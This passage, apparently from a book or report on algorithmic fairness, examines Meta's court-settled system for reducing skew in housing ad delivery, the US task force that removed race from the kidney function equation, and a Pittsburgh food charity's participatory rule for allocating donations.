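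Suppose, with invented figures, that an advert for a flat has a bid of 2 and a quality score of 0.01, and that the best rival advert scores 0.06. If Meta predicts a 3% chance that a user will click, the advert scores 0.07 and wins, but at 2% it scores 0.05 and loses. If users with the lower prediction mostly belong to one ethnic group, few members of that group will see the advert, although the landlord excluded nobody.

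Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*. They developed a method of running paired adverts to separate the platform's influence on the audience from the advertiser's targeting. Delivery was skewed by sex and race even when the targeting was highly inclusive, and both the advert's content and its budget contributed. Content affects Meta's predictions of relevance. Budget can matter because other advertisers compete harder for some users, so an advertiser with a small budget mostly reaches users who cost less to reach.

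The campaign group Global Witness advertised real jobs on Facebook in the UK without targeting either sex, and found large skews in who saw the adverts. Men were 96% of the people shown the advert for mechanics and 75% of those shown the one for pilots. Women were 95% of those shown the advert for nursery nurses and 77% of those shown the one for psychologists. Because the skews ran in opposite directions for different jobs, a general surplus of men or women on Facebook cannot explain them.

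Restricting advertisers' choices had not solved the problem. Imana and colleagues cite an audit of Meta's tools for finding people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. The audit found that demographic bias persisted despite changes Meta had made under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance.

### The settlement and the system built under it

After an investigation by the Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022, alleging that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. The Justice Department described the case as its first challenge to algorithmic bias under that act.

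The court approved a settlement six days later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and stopped offering its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing adverts. It also had to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to reduce disparities in delivery. Meta (2023) describes the goal as making the audience that sees an advert more closely reflect the eligible audience.

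The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Meta calculates each group's share of all the impressions these people received in that period, where an impression is one showing of an advert to one user. This share is the eligible ratio. Once the new advert is running, Meta calculates each group's share of that advert's impressions, the delivery ratio. The gap between the two is

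variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|,

added up over the groups. Despite its name, this is not the variance of ordinary statistics. It is the smallest share of impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to make the two distributions match. Suppose Black users account for 20% of eligible impressions, Hispanic users 20%, White users 50% and everyone else 10%, and that the advert's own impressions divide 12%, 18%, 60% and 10%. The differences are 8, 2, 10 and 0 points, and half their sum is 10%.

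Meta calculates one figure for sex, which users report themselves, and another for race, which it estimates using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method combines the racial mix of people who have a given surname with information on where members of each group live. In an invented example with two groups, 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in a certain postcode. Multiplying the surname odds of 40 to 60 by three gives 2 to 1, or a 67% chance that someone with that surname in that postcode is Black.

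The settlement allows Meta to use these estimates only for aggregate measurements, but errors in them can still distort the totals. Suppose the method counted a fifth of Black users as White and a fifth of White users as Black, whether or not they saw the advert. A true gap of 16 points would then appear as 9.6 points and pass a 10% threshold.

Meta repeats the measurement while the advert runs and adds random noise to protect privacy. A machine learning module then raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. In the auction above, raising the bid for the second user by half would lift the advert's score to 0.07, enough to win. Lowering the bid for the first user by a fifth would reduce the advert's score for that user to 0.058, and it would lose.

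The module receives the latest variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user, but not the user's sex or race. Its adjustments can work only if the embedding carries some information about sex and race, so the system has to rely on proxies to correct a skew that other proxies may have caused.

### The thresholds and the reviewer

The settlement did not set targets for the system. It would expire at the end of 2022 unless the two sides agreed on them, though the court granted a short extension. They reported an agreement on 9 January 2023, in a letter to the judge from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023). The figures below are the minimum shares of housing adverts that had to stay within each limit.

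| Adverts and limit on variance | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions: sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| More than 1,000 impressions: sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| More than 1,000 impressions: estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions: estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
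| At least 300 impressions: sex, 10% or less | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| At least 300 impressions: sex, 5% or less | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| At least 300 impressions: estimated race, 10% or less | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 impressions: estimated race, 5% or less | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |

Under the final targets, 19% of the larger adverts could exceed the 10% limit for race by any amount. The letter gives no reason for choosing these percentages.

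An outside firm, Guidehouse, had to verify that Meta met the targets. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. Guidehouse issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024 and updated the last one that December. According to Imana and colleagues, every four months Meta sent Guidehouse the impression totals for each advert, and Guidehouse recalculated the variances and compared them with the targets. They also report that the firm had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test adverts. A finding that Meta met the targets therefore confirms Meta's arithmetic but is weak evidence that the totals were accurate.

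Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded changes to only two sentences of Meta's help page on special advert categories between 28 June and 1 August. That suggests Meta did not immediately drop the housing category, but it does not show whether the company still runs the VRS or meets the old targets.

### Smaller gaps and fewer viewers

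Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside, as ordinary advertisers. They ran each advert twice, once declared as a housing advert, which switches the VRS on, and once without that label. Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing adverts, so the researchers used six other adverts, two for education and one each for a hair product, golf, insurance and financial services. Each audience came from North Carolina voter records and contained 30,000 people, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Meta does not report viewers' race, so for the race tests the researchers arranged the audiences to make a viewer's location reveal it. Each advert ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. With three audiences for each advert and separate tests for sex and race, they had 36 pairs of runs to compare.

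The VRS reduced racial gaps. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without it, but fell below 10% in every pair with it, and below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was already under 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the VRS.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the adverts that ran with the VRS. Those adverts were bound to look close to their own average. The test shows that the system made the audiences of very different adverts more similar, but it could have missed an error that shifted them all in the same direction.

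When the system was on, the number of different people who saw an advert (its reach) fell by 9.82% on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. Because the budget was fixed, these figures largely measure the same effect. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups compared lost viewers. Philosophers and computer scientists call this levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-served group loses while the other gains nothing. The average is more trustworthy than any single pair because the two copies of each advert went to different audiences, to stop them bidding against each other, and may have faced different competition from other advertisers.

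The extra cost may be avoidable. In another 36 comparisons, the researchers split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex, and compared them with a single $20 campaign under the VRS. The split campaigns usually reached more people in every group. But the researchers knew each person's race and sex from voter records. Landlords normally don't have this information, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers such targeting. The researchers suggest that Meta could split budgets itself, using the estimates it already makes. The experiment does not show how much of the advantage would remain given errors in those estimates.

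Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit adverts, without the settlement's targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair advert under those labels too. Black users made up 60–65% of its audience without the system, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the jobs or credit label. The evidence is limited to one advert tested on three audiences. However, Meta says it uses the same framework for all three categories, and the large correction appeared only in housing, the category with a binding target.

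### What the target made possible and what it excluded

Engineers could build to this definition because the parties had settled most of what such definitions usually leave vague. The harm was that people missed housing adverts because of their sex or race. The reference population was the eligible audience, and the agreement set the tolerance, the dates and who would check. Meta only had to count impressions, although its counts by race relied on estimates. It did not need to know who wanted a flat or would have been a good tenant. In Amsterdam, by contrast, the metric depended on caseworkers' judgements about which investigations had been justified.

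Counting impressions can hide unequal delivery. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible ratio is half and half, the advert's variance by sex is zero. They recommend measuring reach instead, which counts the people who see an advert. They also object that the targets count every advert equally, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 10% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the researchers do not claim that it did so.

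The formula also gives little weight to small groups. If a group makes up 5% of eligible impressions and receives none, variance can be as low as 5%, which meets even the stricter limit. The group's impact ratio, the measure behind the four-fifths rule, would be zero. Because Meta measures sex and race separately, it can also miss disparities between combinations of the two. Suppose an eligible audience is divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and only Black women and White men see the advert. Both variances are zero, although half the eligible audience did not see the advert.

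The complaint had also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin, but the targets cover only sex and race. They also do not test the targeting itself. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly White area, the eligible audience will be mostly White, and an advert whose viewers match that audience will pass.

### Job adverts in the Netherlands and France

European equality bodies have addressed the same kind of skew under a general duty not to discriminate. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users. Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought the complaint. According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm, Global Witness's tests established a presumption of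 discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The Institute held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it finds.

The ruling is not binding, but Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that experts think a court would have to consider it. The Institute did not accept every complaint. Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann says in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) that the tests also showed differences by age, but that the Institute found no age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

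On 10 October 2025, France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion about sex discrimination. It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta disagrees and is assessing its options, according to a spokesperson quoted in NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

Facebook had earlier given a fuller defence in reply to the UK tests. It told Global Witness that its system tries to show people the adverts "they will be most interested in". In effect, this defence replaces the reference population of eligible people with one of interested people. If more men than women want to be mechanics, an advert shown equally often to every interested person would have a mostly male audience and score badly under the housing formula.

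Meta predicts who will be interested in an advert, but it cannot observe interest in people who never see it. If a woman would have applied for the mechanic's job but was not shown the advert, Meta has no click from her with which to correct its prediction. If the system learned from past clicks that women rarely respond to such adverts, it will show them fewer and collect little evidence that it was wrong. Meta could measure this by showing a small share of job adverts to randomly chosen eligible users and comparing how men and women respond. That would fit the Dutch duty to monitor, but the duty, as Prakken d'Oliveira describes it, does not limit how large the remaining difference may be, so somebody would still have to decide how much to allow.

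## The kidney function equation and a definition settled by a task force

In 2021 a US task force recommended a new equation for estimating how well a person's kidneys work. The old equation gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients of the same age and sex with the same blood test result. Researchers can check such estimates against a direct measurement of kidney function, but courts, welfare offices and employers have nothing comparable for their predictions.

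### From a blood test to an estimate

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in millilitres, adjusted to a standard body size. To measure it, clinicians infuse a chemical such as iothalamate and track how quickly the kidneys clear it, as *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* explains. This is impractical for routine care, so laboratories estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level in the blood suggests poor filtration, but it may also mean the person has a lot of muscle.

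Researchers build the equation from people whose GFR they have measured directly. The 2009 version used 8,254 people from ten studies, 31.5% of them Black, according to Titus (2021). In simplified form, the researchers fitted

log(GFR) = b₀ + b₁ × log(creatinine) + b₂ × age + b₃ × female + b₄ × Black,

where the last two terms apply only to women and to Black people. Regression finds the values of b that make the total squared difference between the two sides as small as possible. Undoing the logarithms turns each added term into a multiplier. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is

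estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.159 if Black.

The race multiplier dates from a 1999 equation, whose developers considered 16 possible factors. Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, in *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases*, explain that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than White participants with the same measured GFR. Without an adjustment, the equation would have underestimated their kidney function. The multiplier was about 1.20 in 1999 and 1.16 in 2009. Researchers saw it as an advance at the time because the studies now included a group at high risk of kidney disease. They still do not know what causes the difference in creatinine.

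A Black man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.6 would have an estimate of 18.5 without the race multiplier and 21.4 with it. In the United States, a patient who is not on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. A White man of the same age and creatinine level would qualify at once, but the Black man would have to wait until his creatinine reached about 3.8. If his estimate was falling by three points a year, that would take nearly six months. Cynthia Delgado, who co-chaired the task force, said in Healio's *NKF-ASN task force completes race-eGFR project; ‘more work ahead’* (2021) that this effect on transplant referrals was the biggest concern of those who wanted race removed.

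The multiplier describes an average difference between two broad groups, so it cannot show which figure is closer to this man's true GFR. A patient with one Black and one White parent could receive either estimate, depending on which race a clerk recorded. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* lists the treatment of multiracial patients among the concerns people raised during the review.

### How the task force reached its recommendation

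Some hospitals had already made their own changes. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the multiplier in 2017. Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital kept both estimates but relabelled them "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass". Neil Powe, its chief of medicine, thought the new labels stereotyped ethnic groups even more. The same patient could therefore get different estimates at different hospitals.

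In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation, a patient organisation, and the American Society of Nephrology, which represents kidney specialists, announced a joint task force chaired by Delgado and Powe. Its 14 members included experts in laboratory medicine, drug dosing and public health, and the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN form joint task force* lists two patients among them. Members worked unpaid, told one another their initial leanings and kept their deliberations confidential. Titus reports that they held more than 40 sessions, heard from 97 experts and took testimony from another 450 people, including trainees, clinicians, patients and relatives.

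Before comparing equations, the task force members wrote 30 numbered statements and marked each part as evidence or value. The evidence included the finding that Black Americans have higher creatinine at the same measured GFR, and the values included the principle that an equation should not have disproportionate bias or inaccuracy for any age, sex or race. This made it easier for a critic to see whether a disagreement was about data or values.

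They then listed 26 approaches. These included keeping race, deleting the multiplier, applying it to everyone, using a blended multiplier weighted by the local share of Black patients, and fitting the equation again without race. Others used cystatin C, a different substance in the blood whose standard equation has never needed a race term. Delgado, Baweja and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, describe the six criteria that the task force applied:

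- whether laboratories have a standardised test available;
- how easily they could adopt the approach;
- how diverse the people were whose data went into the equation;
- how well it matches measured GFR;
- what it would change in care, research and the tracking of disease;
- how well it serves patients' own concerns.

The diversity criterion eliminated many options. Seven of the 12 approaches without race came from studies with no Black participants. The members narrowed the list to five and in September 2021 recommended that all US laboratories immediately adopt the 2009 equation refitted without race. They also called for wider use of cystatin C to confirm results, and for more research. Delgado said in the American Society of Nephrology's announcement (2021) that the approach "balanced social justice with scientific rigor".

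The procedure had weaknesses. The sponsors chose the chairs and first members. The original charge was to examine whether race belonged in the equation, but by August 2021 the National Kidney Foundation's *Reassessing Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (2021) described the subject as "how best to remove race modifiers". Several members, including Lesley Inker, also belonged to the group that developed the winning equation. Patients had seats and were given a hearing, but experts made up most of the task force, unlike procedures in which the people affected set the definition themselves. The task force partly made up for these weaknesses by publishing the alternatives and criteria, which let outsiders check whether the recommendation followed from them.

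### How the new equation divides the error

Inker's group tested the equations on 4,050 other people with measured GFR, 14.3% of them Black. Most of the figures below appear in Titus's account. The errors are medians, in millilitres per minute adjusted to a standard body size.

| | 2009 equation with race | 2009 equation, multiplier deleted | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, Black participants | 3.7 too high | 7.1 too low | 3.6 too low |
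| Typical error, others | 0.5 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.9 too high |
| Within 30% of measured GFR, Black participants | 85% | 86% | 87% |
| Within 30% of measured GFR, others | 89% | 89% | 86% |
| Correct disease stage, Black participants | 63% | 59% | 62% |
| Correct disease stage, others | 69% | 69% | 67% |

Deleting the multiplier leaves non-Black patients' estimates unchanged, so the whole burden falls on Black patients. Refitting the equation changes every coefficient. The refitted equation gives the man with a creatinine level of 3.6 an estimate of 19.7, which is between his two earlier figures and qualifies him for the waiting list.

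The 2009 regression could fit a separate level for each group, which kept the average error small in both. Without race, the regression has to fit a single curve between the two groups that minimises the total error across the sample. If creatinine differs between the groups only by the factor of 1.159, and 31.5% of the sample is Black, the curve will give estimates about 10% too low for Black people and 5% too high for everyone else. If half the sample were Black, both errors would be roughly 7%. Inker's group found the same pattern when they varied the mix in their own data: error shifted from one group to the other, but the gap between the groups stayed the same. Each group's share of the error therefore depended on the make-up of the studies, which had not recruited participants for that purpose.

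Whether the new equation satisfies the task force's own value statement depends on the measure. The typical errors for the two groups are almost the same size, 3.6 and 3.9, and the shares of estimates within 30% of the truth are closer than before. But the errors are now in opposite directions. Under the old equation, a Black patient's estimate was typically about 3 points higher than that of another patient with the same measured GFR. Under the new one, it is typically about 7.5 points lower. In the terms used for risk scores, the new equation is further from calibration within groups, because Black and non-Black patients with the same estimate now differ more in true kidney function.

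The new equation also puts slightly fewer people in the correct disease stage in both groups, so accuracy alone cannot justify it. The better argument is based on the consequences of each kind of error. An estimate that is too high can delay diagnosis, specialist care and a transplant. Delgado and colleagues note that kidney failure is nearly three times as common among Black Americans as among White Americans, and that Black patients have historically reached specialists later. For transplant listing, an estimate that is too low, and so leads to earlier care, probably does Black patients less harm than the old equation's overestimates did.

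### Giving back waiting time

Laboratories could choose whether to adopt the new equation. Delgado told Healio that it had taken 14 years for almost all US laboratories to report estimated GFR at all. In October 2026, *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) still described adoption as uneven.

Transplant programmes had no such discretion. From July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the national waiting list, banned calculations that include race. The ban helped new patients but did not restore time to those whose waiting time had already started late. In December 2022 the network's board unanimously approved a retroactive remedy, described in OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Every kidney programme had to search the records of its Black candidates, work out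 whether a calculation without race would have qualified them sooner, and apply for the missing time. UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023) gave programmes until 3 January 2024 to finish.

The remedy also had to use race. Only candidates registered as Black or African American, alone or with another race, were eligible, because HRSA, the federal agency responsible for the network, reasoned that only their estimates had included the multiplier. The network did not require the task force's equation. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) note in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* that the 2022 rule allowed any formula without a race variable. The choice of formula can matter near the cutoff. With a creatinine level of 3.5, the man in the example has an estimate of 19.1 if a programme deletes the multiplier and 20.4 under the 2021 equation, so only the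 first calculation would qualify him.

In an early example, nine patients at Beth Israel Deaconess qualified only because the hospital dropped the multiplier, and they gained an average of 476 days. Nationally, more than 21,000 Black candidates received extra time, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The usual wait for a kidney is three to five years.

These national figures come from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in March 2026, which compared transplant rates before and after the remedy took effect. Mass General Brigham, one of the hospitals involved, reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The increase is modest, and the study's design cannot fully rule out the effects of other changes over the same period. However, the study compared trends across groups,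 and HCPLive (2026) reports no significant change in deceased-donor transplants among non-Black candidates.

That last result does not prove that the remedy disadvantaged nobody. Deceased donors' kidneys are scarce, so moving one candidate up the list moves others down, and a small loss spread over many people would be hard to detect. The argument for the remedy is that the candidates who moved up should already have been ahead, because the old equation had delayed the start of their waiting time. Boston Medical Center adds that transplant centres varied in how consistently they used the modifications, and that longer-term outcomes are still unknown. The remedy also cannot help patients who were never referred for a transplant.

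### Objections over diagnosis, drugs and donors

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equation was already fair in the way that matters, because it led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black people with the same measured GFR. He cites a projection that the new equation would remove the diagnosis of chronic kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. Some of them would lose early treatment they need.

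In the 2021 test data, the old equation did not quite fit that description, because it overestimated GFR by more in Black participants than in others. But the gap was smaller than with the new equation, and Williams is right that removing race made creatinine-based estimates less comparable between the groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reports that Hsu and colleagues also found larger bias and poorer accuracy without race, even after accounting for other influences on creatinine.

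Defenders of the change reply that race is a social category that people apply inconsistently and that hides wide variation within each group. A multiplier can be right on average for Black Americans and wrong for many of them. Delgado also found that the multiplier made conversations with patients harder, because patients worried that their appearance would determine their treatment. These are reasons to accept some loss of accuracy, but they do not show that the loss is harmless.

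Both Inker's and Hsu's groups saw cystatin C as a way to reduce the conflict. When Inker's group combined it with creatinine and left out race, estimates were typically only 0.1 too low for Black participants and 2.9 too high for others. But in 2021 only about 2% of US laboratories ran the cystatin C test themselves, and Medicare paid $18.52 for it, compared with $5.12 for creatinine. At that rate, adding it to all 250 million creatinine tests a year would have cost about $4.6 billion. Using it only for people with suspected kidney disease, as the task force proposed, would be much cheaper and could catch many of the mistaken changes in diagnosis that worry Williams.

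In drug dosing, overestimating and underestimating kidney function carry different risks. A Black man of 50 whose old estimate was 32 would now get about 29, which could put him below a cutoff of 30 for a medicine he needs. A non-Black patient whose estimate rises may receive a dose that his kidneys cannot clear. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and US pharmacy organisations nevertheless called in June for medication decisions to switch to estimates without race. Consistency is a good reason for this, but which error is safer depends on the drug. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes that the studies behind the equations typically excluded people with cancer, so neither version has much direct support for dosing chemotherapy.

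A lower estimate could also exclude a healthy Black person who wants to donate a kidney, while a higher one could make another donor's kidneys look better than they are. Clinics usually guard against these errors by measuring GFR directly before donation, and *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* says an estimate cannot replace that measurement. The measurement doesn't help a volunteer whom a clinic has already turned away on the estimate alone.

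The task force also compared only Black and non-Black patients, leaving other groups largely unexamined, because the US studies had included too few people from those groups. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* cites preliminary evidence that the 2009 equation significantly overestimated GFR in Indians. GMJ News' *New kidney function equations show promise across ethnic groups* (2026) reports that two newer equations were more accurate across ethnic groups in a UK cohort, particularly for South Asians, though researchers have yet to test whether using them improves patients' health. An equation chosen for the United States may therefore be a poor choice elsewhere.

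### What made agreement possible

The task force could compare all its options with measured GFR. Williams and Inker disagree about which errors to accept, but they can test their claims against the same kind of measurement. No such measurement was available for COMPAS, which relied on arrest records, or for Amsterdam, which relied on its employees' judgements. Such a measurement is not always available in medicine either, as with the hospital risk score that used spending to represent illness.

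Agreement was also easier because one decision, transplant listing, dominated the debate. Delayed listing was a specific harm tied to a known cutoff, and correcting it meant preferring errors in one direction. Agreement is weakest where the same number is used for other purposes, such as dosing drugs. A court score used for detention, sentencing and referral to treatment has this problem from the start.

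The change was also inexpensive, because laboratories already measured creatinine and mainly had to reprogram their software. An employer that wanted an equally good check on a hiring test would have to hire some of the applicants it now rejects and see how they performed.

Finally, kidney medicine had organisations whose advice most of the profession was prepared to consider, and a transplant network that could enforce part of it. The task force could only make recommendations to laboratories, and their practice still varied five years later, while the network banned race from transplant calculations within a year. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a KFF brief, reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from tools based on race. No body comparable to the task force or the network sets the fairness criterion for every US court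 that uses a risk score.

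## A food charity's allocation rule and definitions set by those affected

Experts made up most of the kidney task force, whereas at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, people who give, carry and receive donated food helped write the rule for sharing it out. The rule is a procedurally chosen definition of fairness, meaning that its authority comes from how people chose it. This differs from process fairness, which concerns how a system makes each decision, such as what information it uses and whether people can contest the result.

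A system can use inputs that people consider fair without giving them a say in its rules, and it can give them a say without using such inputs. Suppose a bank decides by itself to base loans only on income and repayment history, and all its customers consider those inputs fair. Its process is fair in that respect, although no customer had a say in the criterion. Now suppose tenants vote, after an open debate, to rank people on a housing list partly by what the neighbours say about them. They chose the rule democratically, but an applicant whom a neighbour dislikes can still complain that the process is unfair.

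### From pairwise choices to a shared rule

Shops and caterers call 412 Food Rescue when they have surplus food. A dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day one dispatcher might place more than 100 donations, often with whichever organisation was convenient. 20% of the organisations were getting 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to lighten the dispatchers' work and spread the food more evenly. But sending more of it to poorer areas could mean longer drives for volunteers, and staff were unsure how to balance need against distance.

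Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year building the rule with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six donors. The participants considered eight factors drawn from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate and median income where an organisation's clients live, the number of clients, and the time since it last received a donation. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, which could have prompted guesses about clients' race, sex or age.

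In the first session, a website showed each participant two invented organisations and asked which should get a donation. After 40 to 50 such choices, the researchers fitted a model to that person's answers. It assumes that the person attaches a typical utility, or degree of preference, to every organisation x:

μ(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ,

where the x values describe the organisation on each factor and the β values are the weights the person implicitly gives those factors. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds normally distributed noise to each utility and assumes that the person picks whichever organisation then comes out higher. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best reproduce the person's answers.

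In an invented example, a participant's weights are 2 for poverty, 1 for time since the last donation and −1.5 for travel time, with each factor measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A shelter with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 has a utility of 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.6, or 1.1. A pantry with values of 0.2, 1 and 0.1 has a utility of 0.4 + 1 − 0.15, or 1.25. If the noise in the difference between the two utilities has a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that this person will choose the pantry about 56% of the time.

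Participants could also write a scoring rule themselves by giving points to each factor. Fifteen people did so, and 14 of them answered another 50 questions that tested both versions. On average, the fitted models matched 83% of their answers and the handwritten rules matched 78%. The fitted models ranged from 94% for one food pantry employee to 56% for one volunteer. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had earlier put their accuracy at roughly 90%. Ten of the 15 then chose the fitted model as the version that better represented their views.

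When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The Borda count, a voting method from the 18th century, combines the rankings. With m options, an option gets m − 1 points from each model that ranks it first, m − 2 from each that ranks it second, and so on down to zero. In this invented example, five models rank three organisations:

| | Three models | Two models | Total points |
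|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 1st (2 points each) | 3rd (0 points each) | 6 |
| Shelter | 2nd (1 point each) | 1st (2 points each) | 7 |
| After-school club | 3rd (0 points each) | 2nd (1 point each) | 2 |

The shelter wins because every model ranks it first or second. The software shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring organisations and how each group of participants ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final decision.

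All but one of the participants who discussed the matter thought some groups should have more influence than others. Averaging their suggestions gave the charity's staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Because only three staff members took part, each of their models received about 15 votes, while each recipient organisation's model received three.

The people who eat the food had no vote. They generally don't know how the food reaches them, and the charity had no contact details for them, so Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent them. All but one of the participants were White, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700. The rule therefore reflects the views of people who run the service more than people who depend on it.

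### Effects on who gets the food

Lee and colleagues tested the rule on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared its allocations with those the dispatchers had made.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' rule |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Gini index (0 if all receive the same, 100 if one receives everything) | 68 | 42 |
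| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where clients live | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income where clients live | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The rule spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poor areas and shortened the typical trip. Both equity and efficiency could improve because the charity's dispatchers had been choosing recipients under time pressure and partly from memory. The charity had expected to give up some efficiency for equity, and a rule that favoured the poorest areas more strongly might still require that.

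These gains come from a simulation and would probably be smaller in practice. The researchers screened out organisations that were closed or did not take a given kind of food, but a real organisation may also have no storage space left or nobody free to answer the phone, which the dispatchers had to work around.

The Gini index also depends on a choice the participants had not settled, because it counts donations per organisation and they disagreed about whether to favour large organisations. Those in the study served between 20 and 500 clients a month, so a typical carload of 60 meals provides three meals for each client of the smallest and about one meal for every eight clients of the largest. A lottery among eligible organisations scored 32 on the index, better than the participants' rule, but it took no account of need.

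The results also do not show that participation was necessary to achieve them. Yuan, Lo and colleagues (2019) designed a matching algorithm themselves, using data from the same charity, and report that it also made the distribution much fairer. Participation can, however, give people a reason to accept the rule. All the participants told Lee and colleagues that being included made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer and more trustworthy. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because these people had volunteered for the project and come to know the researchers. One volunteer still called the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty, income and access to food.

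The staff also learned from the models that some of their colleagues favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones, and that volunteers cared less about driving time than the staff had assumed.

### Measuring the fairness of a process

Formal measures of process fairness are rare. Only four of the 20 measures that Bian and You tabulate are procedural, and three of those come from one paper. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, score a model by the share of people who consider every input it uses fair:

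process fairness = |U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ| / |U|,

where U is everyone who answered the survey, U₁ is the set of people who accept the first input, and so on. Suppose that ten people judge a model that uses prior offences, age and sex. All ten accept prior offences, three object to age and four object to sex. If the three who object to age also object to sex, the score is 60%. If seven different people object, it is 30%.

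Adding an input can never raise this basic score, and a model that uses no information about anyone gets a perfect one, so the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also proved that an unpopular input lowers the score less when the model already uses others, because some of the people who object to it have already objected to those. This property lets a computer search quickly for a set of inputs that balances accuracy and process fairness. But a developer who has already included one widely disliked input may also be able to add another with little further drop in the score.

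People's views about an input may change when they learn its effects, which the researchers note people are bad at predicting. The researchers therefore asked three questions about each input: whether using it is fair, whether using it is fair if it makes predictions more accurate, and whether using it is fair if it makes one group more likely to be wrongly labelled high risk. Which answer counts depends on the input's effects in the data. If age improves accuracy, for example, the second version of the measure uses people's answers to the second question about age.

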